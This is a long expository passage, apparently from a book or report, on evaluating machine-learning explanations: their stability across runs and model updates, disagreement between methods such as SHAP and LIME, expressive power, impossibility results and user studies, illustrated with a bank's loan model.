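If two applicants are almost identical and the model gives them almost the same score, they should get almost the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring this with a local Lipschitz estimate. For an input x and its explanation E(x), it is the largest value of this ratio over all nearby inputs x′:

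L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for vector distance. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among nearby inputs.

Suppose each feature in the bank's simple model (0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × savings) can take any value from 0 to 1. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. Raising income by 0.1 therefore moves its attribution by 0.05, a ratio of 0.5. No other small change gives a higher ratio, so L is 0.5 for every applicant. If a more complex model's explanation moved by 0.3 for the same step, the ratio would be 3.

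A program can't check every nearby input, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst one within a small radius. The search computed up to 200 explanations for each input, or up to 40 for the slower methods, LIME and SHAP. It may miss the worst case, so the result is a lower bound. For categorical data, where small changes make no sense, they compared each case only with real cases close to it.

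LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a small neural network. Adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the network's confidence but considerably changed the explanations, especially LIME's. An invisible change to one photograph of a bull mastiff left the predicted probability at 0.73 but produced a very different saliency map.

Some of the instability may have been random variation between runs. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* notes that random sampling inside a method can lower its stability. The Lipschitz estimate amplifies this variation because it divides by the distance between inputs, so even slight noise produces a large ratio when the inputs are very close. A tester should first rerun the method on one unchanged input and measure how much the explanation changes.

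There is no ideal value of L, because a truthful explanation has to change when the model's behavior does. If a model refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, applicants who earn $39,900 and $40,100 get different decisions and ought to get different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss a harder case, in which an image model relies partly on background noise that matters for some images and not others. They think an explanation should include the noise if the reader is an engineer debugging the model, but omit it if the reader wants to understand the subject being modeled, even if that makes the explanation steadier than the model. Omitting the noise makes the explanation somewhat less faithful to the model, which seems hard to justify when the reader wants to know why this model refused her.

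It is possible to make explanations steadier by design. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the ratio for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered inputs, and for a version of LIME:

L = largest gradient of the model ÷ 2σ

Here σ is the typical size of the alterations. Doubling σ halves the limit, however many features there are, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area. For an applicant just below a cut-off, that average may hide what she needs to know.

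### Using different methods on one prediction

Many practitioners run several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

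Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that both had bankruptcy as a top feature, but it counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the number of shared features divided by k, which is 2/3 for the two top-three lists above. Three stricter measures count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign or both match. The other two compare how the two explanations order a set of features chosen by the user.

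They then compared six methods on four datasets. In one of these, COMPAS, the model used seven features of criminal defendants to predict whether they were at high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

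Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the bank's simple model, the gradient of each feature is its weight: 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for savings. The contributions for the applicant who scores 1, measured against the average applicant, were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, which rank the features in the opposite order. The gradient measures what a small change in a feature would do to her score, while the contributions measure what sets her apart from the average applicant. The bank can choose between them by deciding which of these it wants to tell her.

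In practice, people often choose between conflicting explanations on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two, compared with 7% for gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), the custom of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%), and a better match with intuition (32%), which favors plausible explanations.

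Fourteen of the participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Only two suggested checking a measure such as fidelity, and the other twelve used personal rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. The study's often-repeated figure of 86% is these twelve of fourteen people, so it is weak evidence about practitioners in general.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with engineers controlling how much they disagree. The resulting model might be easier to explain, but because it was trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

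### Comparing equally accurate models

If low debt and large savings nearly always go together, a model that uses only debt and one that uses only savings can be about equally accurate. Their explanations should still differ, because a method that gave both models the same explanation would be wrong about at least one.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens with SHAP. The study covered 24 datasets and five models, four of which combine many decision trees. The fifth, logistic regression, adds up weighted features. The study compared explanations only for cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the test cases.

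The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three features. For COMPAS defendants whom both types of model classified as high-risk, the main feature was prior convictions in one of the tree models and age in logistic regression.

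Part of the gap comes from the models' structure. In a linear model, the attribution for debt depends only on debt, but a tree model can learn that debt matters mainly when savings are low, so its attribution for debt can depend on savings too. Thackshanaramana argues that more training data won't close the gap when features interact in this way.

The evidence for the type of model as the main cause is less tidy than the paper's title suggests:

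- Accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for the best tree model, so the models weren't quite equal.
- The study used an exact version of SHAP for trees and a sampled version for logistic regression, which may account for a little of the gap.
- With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap was 0.08 instead of 0.26.
- Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55, close to the 0.51 to 0.53 between different types of model in the same experiment.

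As a control for random variation in training, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost, one of the tree models, with new seeds and got perfectly matching explanations. But XGBoost probably makes no random choices at its default settings, so retraining probably just rebuilt the same model.

Two models can agree about every real applicant and still disagree about combinations of features that no real applicant has, such as low debt and no savings in a population where everyone with low debt has savings. SHAP creates such combinations when it fills in hidden features, so its explanations can reflect a real difference in behaviour that the test data don't show.

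So most of this disagreement is probably not a fault in the explanations, but it is still a problem for the applicant. Her bank may have chosen between two equally good models on grounds unrelated to her, such as ease of maintenance, and that choice determined the reason she was given.

### Comparing explanations before and after an update

Organisations retrain models as new data come in, and an update can change the explanation for someone whose details and decision have stayed the same. For images, a common measure of the change is the overlap between the highlighted regions of two saliency maps:

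overlap = pixels highlighted in both maps ÷ pixels highlighted in either map

The overlap between two maps is 1 minus the Jaccard distance, computed on pixels instead of features. If each map highlights 1,000 pixels and they share 700, the overlap is 700 ÷ 1,300, or 0.54.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, used it to study three neural networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts more of the network. To rule out changes that came from corrected mistakes, they kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They made the maps with two similar methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, and got these average overlaps:

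| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations look the most consistent when they are made with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201's do when they are made with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but only the top two networks change places. The result still supports their main point, that a claim about how consistent a model's explanations are has to name the explanation method. Otherwise, a company could publish whichever result looked better.

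Nobody knows which ranking is right or whether a high overlap was desirable. Fine-tuning changed the networks, and a network can reach the same correct answer using different parts of the image. In that case its map should change. A tester would need separate evidence that the network still used the same parts before calling the change a fault.

#### When advice expires

Model updates matter most when people act on an explanation. Suppose the refused applicant follows her counterfactual explanation by reducing her debt from $21,000 to $12,000 over a year, then applies again. In the meantime, the bank has retrained its model, and the new one gives her 57 points when she needs 60.

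The explanation was true of the model that refused her, so a fidelity test would have passed it. Counterfactuals are especially fragile when the model changes because they describe the smallest change that works, which leaves the applicant barely past the approval threshold. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that differences between equally good models carry over to any action based on their explanations, including counterfactual advice. Thackshanaramana points out that the advice can also depend on the type of model. If the bank replaces a linear model with a tree model, an applicant may have to change different features, even if both models refuse her today.

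The bank could check for this before it switches models, by applying the new one to the changes it has recommended:

surviving advice = recommended changes that the new model would approve ÷ recommended changes issued

If the share is low, the bank could honour its old advice for a fixed period. It could also add a margin by telling applicants to reduce their debt to $10,000 instead of $12,000, but some would pay off more than they needed to.

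#### How users react to changed explanations

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested what happens when an update changes a model's explanations but not its predictions. In their first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous with the help of a model, which showed the two features that contributed most to each prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the participants learned that the model had been updated. They then judged 15 more with one of three new models. All three gave the same predictions on these mushrooms, but their explanations shared an average of 100%, 60% or 10% of their features with the explanations the old model would have given.

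These were real changes in the model. For example, the researchers retrained one version mostly on mushrooms with smooth caps, so cap texture no longer helped it tell them apart and rarely appeared in its explanations.

Participants noticed the changes, but the changes had no reliable effect on how often they followed the model, how much they said they trusted it or how satisfied they were. Among the 98 participants who had best understood the old model, those who perceived more change tended to think the new model was more accurate. All three new models gave the same answers, so a larger change in explanations was not evidence of greater accuracy.

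A second experiment used loans, a subject people have opinions about. In a pilot study, 184 people had rated income, credit score and loan amount as relevant to whether someone repays, and features such as the applicant's state as irrelevant. The update moved the explanations towards the relevant features for some participants and away from them for others. The first group reported more trust and satisfaction and the second group less, but again the changes had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model.

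Participants seemed to care less about whether the explanations had changed than about whether they found the new ones plausible. Users could therefore welcome a worse model whose explanations are familiar, or distrust a better one that has learned something surprising. But the explanations were very simple, and participants never learned whether their answers were right, so people who use a model for months might react differently.

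### Consistent but wrong

Explanations can get perfect scores on these measures without depending on the model. A program that gave every applicant the same answer, such as "debt −18", would have a distance of 0 in all five comparisons and a local Lipschitz estimate of 0. A saliency method that always highlighted the whole image would have perfect overlap between its explanations before and after any update.

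Hwang and colleagues found a less obvious example in a method that people use in practice. A program can use K-means to sort the training cases into 100 groups, with one typical case to represent each group in the background, instead of drawing 100 background cases at random. The groups are much the same every time, so SHAP's explanations are much steadier than with random sampling. The researchers then compared the explanations with a reference that used all the training cases as background. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top-three list differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random sampling.

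The explanations with K-means compare a borrower with 100 typical cases, some of which may combine values that no real borrower has. They aren't exactly mistakes, but they answer a slightly different question. Someone who chose a background by consistency alone would pick K-means and might never notice the difference.

Consistency tests are therefore better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. If two runs give explanations that are far apart, at least one must be at least half that distance from the correct answer, but two that are close together could both be far from it. It makes sense to check reruns before testing fidelity, because reruns are easy to interpret and a noisy method makes every other score unreliable.

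### Two remedies

Hwang and colleagues recommend that nobody present a single SHAP run as the explanation. They would run it several times and report how much the results vary. This is their report for the applicant whose top three features changed completely:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
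| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

They call a feature part of the stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. No feature qualifies here, so the bank shouldn't name any of them as the main reason based on one run. The median applicant in the same dataset has a stable core of three features, so for many people the extra runs would mostly confirm the list.

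Five runs take five times as much computation as one, but averaging them improves the explanation. SHAP values are averages over the background cases, so the mean of five runs with 100 cases each equals the result of one run with all 500, as long as the program uses every subset of features. A bank could send applicants the averaged explanation and keep the full table for its auditors. It isn't known how applicants would react to the table, and Hwang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

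One weakness of the method is that K-means would look excellent in such a report. The method also doesn't cover other models the bank might have used. Thackshanaramana proposes a score for comparing models, the average rank correlation between the explanations that several models give for the same case. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the study's own data, so a bank would have to set its own, and it would need several trained models to compute the score.

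The other remedy is to decide what explanations can refer to before training begins. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B around a library of more than 33,000 concepts with names and descriptions. Part of the model is designed so that the score for each possible next word is a sum:

score = Σ contributions of the concepts + remainder

The concepts stay the same in every training run, although the model's parameters differ. Methods that look for concepts after training lack this advantage. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, a popular method of this kind, find different sets of features when researchers change their random seed.

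A fixed set of concepts makes two explanations easier to compare because they use the same terms, but the explanations can still disagree. The credit models above had fixed, named features, and their explanations still changed from run to run and from model to model. The same name can also refer to different information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If that happened in one training run but not the next, the two explanations could look identical while the models relied on different information.

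## What can each form of explanation express?

The same explanation can be accurate for two models that behave differently if its form cannot express the difference. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's definition of expressive power, which is the "language" or structure of the explanations a method can generate, such as if-then rules, decision trees, weighted sums or natural language. The term goes back at least to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, which *Understanding the data* cites for comparing the kinds of rules that programs could extract from neural networks.

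Expressiveness, then, is the range of model behaviour that a form of explanation can state. It depends partly on vocabulary. A saliency map can mark a necktie, but a reader can't see from it whether the tie's colour or its shape mattered. It also depends on how the form combines its terms, as this table shows for the usual version of each form:

| Form | Interactions between features | Thresholds | Uncertainty | Scope | What would change the outcome |
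|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (including SHAP) | Only with extra terms | No | Only with added ranges | Usually one case | Only if the model is linear |
| Rule | Yes | Yes | Only with an error rate | All cases that meet its conditions | Partly |
| Decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each branch shows how mixed its cases are | All cases | Yes |
| Counterfactual | No | One point past the threshold | No | One case | Yes, for one change |
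| Similar examples | No | No | Partly, if their outcomes differ | Unclear | Only with a contrasting example |
| Concepts | Depends on how they are combined | Depends | Depends | One case or all | Depends |
| Free text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any | Yes |

The refused loan applicant's rule and counterfactual show how much a true explanation can leave out. She earns $38,000, so cutting her debt from $21,000 to $18,000 would bring it below half her income, and the rule would no longer apply. The bank would still refuse her, because the smallest cut that would get her approved is to $12,000. The rule covers one way to be refused and leaves open whether there are others. It also doesn't show which of its two conditions, high debt or low savings, mattered more. The counterfactual gives her a target but doesn't show whether saving more would have worked too.

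A decision tree assigns an outcome to every applicant, and an applicant can follow another branch to see what would change hers. But if the tree is a surrogate for the model, its outcomes may differ from the model's.

Ordinary attributions account for a prediction without showing how reliable it is, a limitation that is easy to overlook. In Molnar's example, a model gives two patients each a 4% probability of cancer, but one figure may rest on much better evidence than the other.

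### Different models, same attribution

Suppose an applicant has low debt (x₁ = 1) and large savings (x₂ = 1). One bank's model multiplies the two features, x₁·x₂, so an applicant needs both. Another bank's model averages them, 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂. Both models give her a score of 1 and give 0 to the baseline applicant, who has neither.

With two features, the Shapley value of low debt is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In the product, it adds 0 if it comes first, because savings are still missing, and 1 if it comes second, so the average is 0.5. In the sum, it adds 0.5 either way. The same is true of savings, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for each feature in both models.

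Now suppose she takes on more debt, which sets x₁ to 0. Her score falls to 0 in the first model but only to 0.5 in the second. In a third model that needs just one of the two features, it would stay at 1, and the attribution for that model is also 0.5 and 0.5. If c is the score that either feature earns alone, then:

Shapley value = ½(c − 0) + ½(1 − c) = ½

The c cancels out, although it is exactly what she needs to know.

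There are ways to put this information back. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes Break Down, a method that reports contributions for a particular order of features, because the order matters when a model doesn't simply add them up. Another option is a separate term for the combination:

| Model | Low debt | Large savings | Both together | Score without low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
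| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averages them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Needs either | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The three models now look different, but a full list of such terms has 2ⁿ − 1 numbers for n features, or 15 for four features and 1,023 for ten.

### A limit on attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is much more general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, and SHAP has both:

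- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

Suppose a model uses only income, and gives the baseline applicant 40 points and our applicant 60. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be +20, whatever the score does at other incomes. If the score rises steadily with income, earning a little more would help her. But if the score peaks at 80 for a lower income and is already falling at hers, earning a little more would hurt.

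The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that, for each of the two behaviors she wants to tell apart, some possible model behaves that way within the range and is piecewise linear, with a few pieces, outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this last condition.

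Suppose she asks whether the score rises or falls with a feature. Let specificity be the chance of a right answer in the worst case when it rises, and sensitivity the same when it falls. Then, for anyone who uses only the attribution:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, so a rising model and a falling model can share an attribution. Someone who answers "rising" with probability p from this attribution alone is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5), so the attribution guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin.

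This is a worst case, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to interpret. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed both the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

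The direction test was a rather crude way to interpret attributions because it ignored whether a feature was above or below the baseline. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, an applicant whose income is below the baseline gets a negative attribution for it. Setting the baseline to each feature's minimum avoids this ambiguity. Integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline, but still often performed close to chance.

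Several things remain possible. All the methods tested can recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For anything else, the surest approach is to run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting that a feature matters after n random queries:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. But answering an applicant who asks about one specific change takes only one query, because the bank can run its model with her debt at $12,000.

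Rankings are also limited when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If debt and savings are collinear, for example, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that allowed ties could at least show that neither reliably comes first.

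### What extra detail costs the reader

Some forms of explanation can state certain patterns only at great length. Robnik-Šikonja describes a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of three features equal 1. When any one of them is hidden, both answers are equally likely, so a method that hides one feature at a time gives each of them a score of 0.5. These scores identify the right features but not the pattern. Rules can state the pattern, but they need four combinations of values for each answer, or 512 if there are ten features, while ordinary language needs only one sentence.

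In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens' food preferences or medicines, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report by the same team, recommends dairy or vegetables if an alien is "rainy and grumpy or calm". Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether a suggestion was right.

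The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed a practice round and didn't take too long over a question. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Addition to the rules | Range tested | Extra seconds each, medicine | Extra seconds each, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly defined concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
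| A term in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| A line | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| A repetition of a relevant condition | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repetition wasn't statistically significant. The effect of length was significant in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and results table differ on which one.

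People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster with rules that spelled out a concept each time than with rules that defined it once and then used its name. If that holds for loans, a bank that uses "overstretched" to mean having high debt and low savings may shorten its explanations but slow its readers down. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result changes when the concept is familiar, which matters for explanations built from concepts.

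None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The analysis also left out more than half of the recruits, most of them because they failed the practice questions. Refused loan applicants aren't screened this way, so complex rules may cause more errors among them than in this experiment.

### Do richer explanations raise trust?

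An explanation can be richer because it contains more information about the model or because it puts the same information into more expressive language, and researchers have tried both in experiments.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) presents interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. In an experiment with 236 people estimating house prices, those who saw intervals made better estimates than those who saw no explanation, and chose to rely on the model more often. Feature importance scores and ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect.

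The paper calls intervals superior to the other explanations, but it found no significant differences between the types of explanation. Its results support only the claim that intervals are better than no explanation. The effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Intervals also didn't help people predict the model's output, so the extra reliance may not have come from understanding the model better.

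Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, expressed explanations as written stories instead. They gave GPT-4 a prediction with its SHAP values and asked for a plausible story of at most eight sentences about the most important features. Laypeople called the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, although they didn't see SHAP plots for comparison in that survey.

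In another survey, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions using both stories and plots:

| Question | Correct or agreeing, with stories | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reason? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which decision would you make? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

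The first two differences are statistically significant. But each question was about a different applicant, so the stories may have had easier cases, which could explain some of the gap. People seemed to understand the explanations better but were no more likely to agree with the model. The surveys didn't directly measure trust in the model, and finding a story convincing is not the same as trusting the model.

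A test with images suggests that a convincing story may depend little on the explanation. GPT-4 wrote stories about why a model had misclassified a photograph, with or without being given the counterfactual. People rated the stories at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when GPT-4 had the counterfactual, and in 66.8% when it didn't. For a lighthouse mistaken for a missile, the counterfactual was that blurring a cloud changed the classification. The story added that the cloud's shape and position might resemble a missile's trail, which the blurring hadn't shown.

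Putting an attribution into words can't restore information that the attribution lost. If two features each have an attribution of 0.5, GPT-4 can't tell from those numbers whether the model multiplies the features or averages them. Yet the rules for writing narrative explanations in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) require the text to identify the cause-effect mechanisms behind a prediction. A language model that receives only attributions would have to guess those mechanisms.

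Readers can't easily catch such guesses. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that assumptions a language model adds can't be checked against the SHAP values, and explores perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, as an alternative. Perplexity seems closer to a test of plausibility than of fidelity. Even facts that readers could check can be wrong. One of Martens and colleagues' published examples says that an applicant lives in his own house, but the data show that he rents. The risk is greater if stories also make people follow bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that narratives increased reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

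### Counting the questions an explanation can answer

A practical way to measure expressiveness is to list the questions that users ask and count how many the explanation lets them answer correctly:

expressiveness = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

The refused applicant might ask these five:

| Question | Attribution | Rule | Counterfactual | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
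| Which feature lowered my score most, compared with the average applicant? | Debt | – | – | – |
| What change would get me approved? | – | – | Debt of $12,000 | – |
| Would reducing my debt to $15,000 be enough? | – | – | No | – |
| Would the model refuse someone with my finances but ten years in work? | – | Yes | – | – |
| How certain is the model? | – | – | – | – |
| **Score** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |

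The third answer assumes that the bank tells her $12,000 is the smallest reduction that works, and that more debt never raises a score. Together, the first three forms answer four of the five questions, and the bank could answer the last by adding a measure of uncertainty.

The result depends heavily on which questions are on the list. A company selling attributions could fill it with questions about which feature mattered most, so the bank should collect questions from applicants before it chooses a form of explanation. It can then get most of the correct answers by running the model. The bank can show that a form can't answer a question by finding two models with the same explanation but different correct answers, as with the product and the sum.

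Some of this can be tested without participants. DFKI, the German research centre that produced an online catalogue of technical metrics, describes a test for rules in which a program changes an input until it no longer meets the rule's conditions, then checks whether the prediction changes. The applicant's rule would do badly on this test if the program lowered her debt to $18,000, because the model would still refuse her.

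An evaluation should count wrong answers separately. A language model could answer all five questions, but if it wrongly told her that $15,000 was enough, she could spend months paying off debt and be refused again.

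## Does the explanation help people predict the model?

Readers may learn nothing from an explanation even if it matches the model, stays the same from run to run and is detailed enough to answer the right questions. Researchers can only find out whether people learn from an explanation by testing them. The table shows the main ways to do this, using a loan officer at the invented bank as the example.

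| Measure | What the loan officer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts whether the model will approve a new applicant | Knowing who is likely to repay may be enough |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees a refusal, then predicts what the model would do if the applicant's debt fell to $15,000 | The changed case may be unrealistic |
| Stating the rule | Writes down how the model decides | Somebody has to judge the answers |
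| Finding errors | Picks out applicants whom the model scores badly | It also takes knowledge of lending |
| Self-report | Rates their own understanding from 1 to 7 | People may overrate themselves |

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the second measure to compare language models' stated reasons for their own answers with feature attributions put into words. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants did a similar task in reverse, changing one attribute as little as possible to alter the output. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) studies error-finding by testing whether written explanations help people work out the limits of a system that answers questions about images.

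### Running a forward-simulation study

Suppose the bank wants to know whether SHAP helps its loan officers predict the model. A sound study would have these steps:

1. Divide the officers into two groups at random and show both groups the same training cases with the model's outputs. Only one group also sees the explanations.
2. Show everyone new applicants, without outputs or explanations, and ask them to predict each output.
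3. Choose these applicants so that nobody can succeed just by knowing about lending.
4. Require an answer for every applicant.
5. Compare the two groups:

gain = share of outputs predicted with explanations − share predicted without

If the officers who saw explanations correctly predict 70% of the outputs and the others predict 62%, the gain from the explanations is 8 percentage points. Without the second group, the bank might attribute all 70% to the explanations.

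The second step matters because many explanations give away the output. SHAP values add up to the gap between an applicant's score and the average, so anyone who knows the average can calculate the score without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had seen explained. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw the AI's classification after each of their predictions during training, but not during the test.

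Outside knowledge is harder to deal with. One of Hase and Bansal's models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and it was right about 83% of the time, so someone who knew everyone's real income could have predicted about 83% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, so that the same person would score only 50%. But half of the test cases are then mistakes, far more than a user would normally see.

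*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tells participants to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. This is probably a weaker safeguard, because someone who has no idea what the model will do is likely to give their own answer anyway. The study also has language models make the same predictions, which is cheaper, and uses the human participants to check whether the results are similar.

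The fourth step stops people from skipping hard cases. If they could skip them, an explanation that covered only a few cases well would look better than it is.

### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. They used the income model and another that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each participant predicted outputs first without explanations and then with them, so there was no separate control group.

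The five methods were LIME, Anchor (a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction), a series of small edits that reverses the prediction, the most similar typical case (a "prototype"), and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
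|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 63% to 71% accuracy, depending on the column. Only two changes were statistically significant: LIME's on incomes and the prototype's in counterfactual simulation. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result on average. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement of 5 points.

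The gains may also have come from practice, because participants answered the same questions twice. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

One failure shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The model judged a review positive, and Anchor's rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The researchers replaced three words, including "bittersweet", and the model judged the new version negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing that word, so it gave participants no information about the new version. The other methods didn't help much either, and only 7 of 13 answers were right.

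### Showing people the model's formula

Instead of explaining single predictions, a bank could show people how the whole model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model had two features:

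price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version had eight features but made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups each used one of the two versions, with its formula shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. After ten training apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

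#### Predicting the model

The published version (2021) gives the average error in guessing the model's prediction:

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
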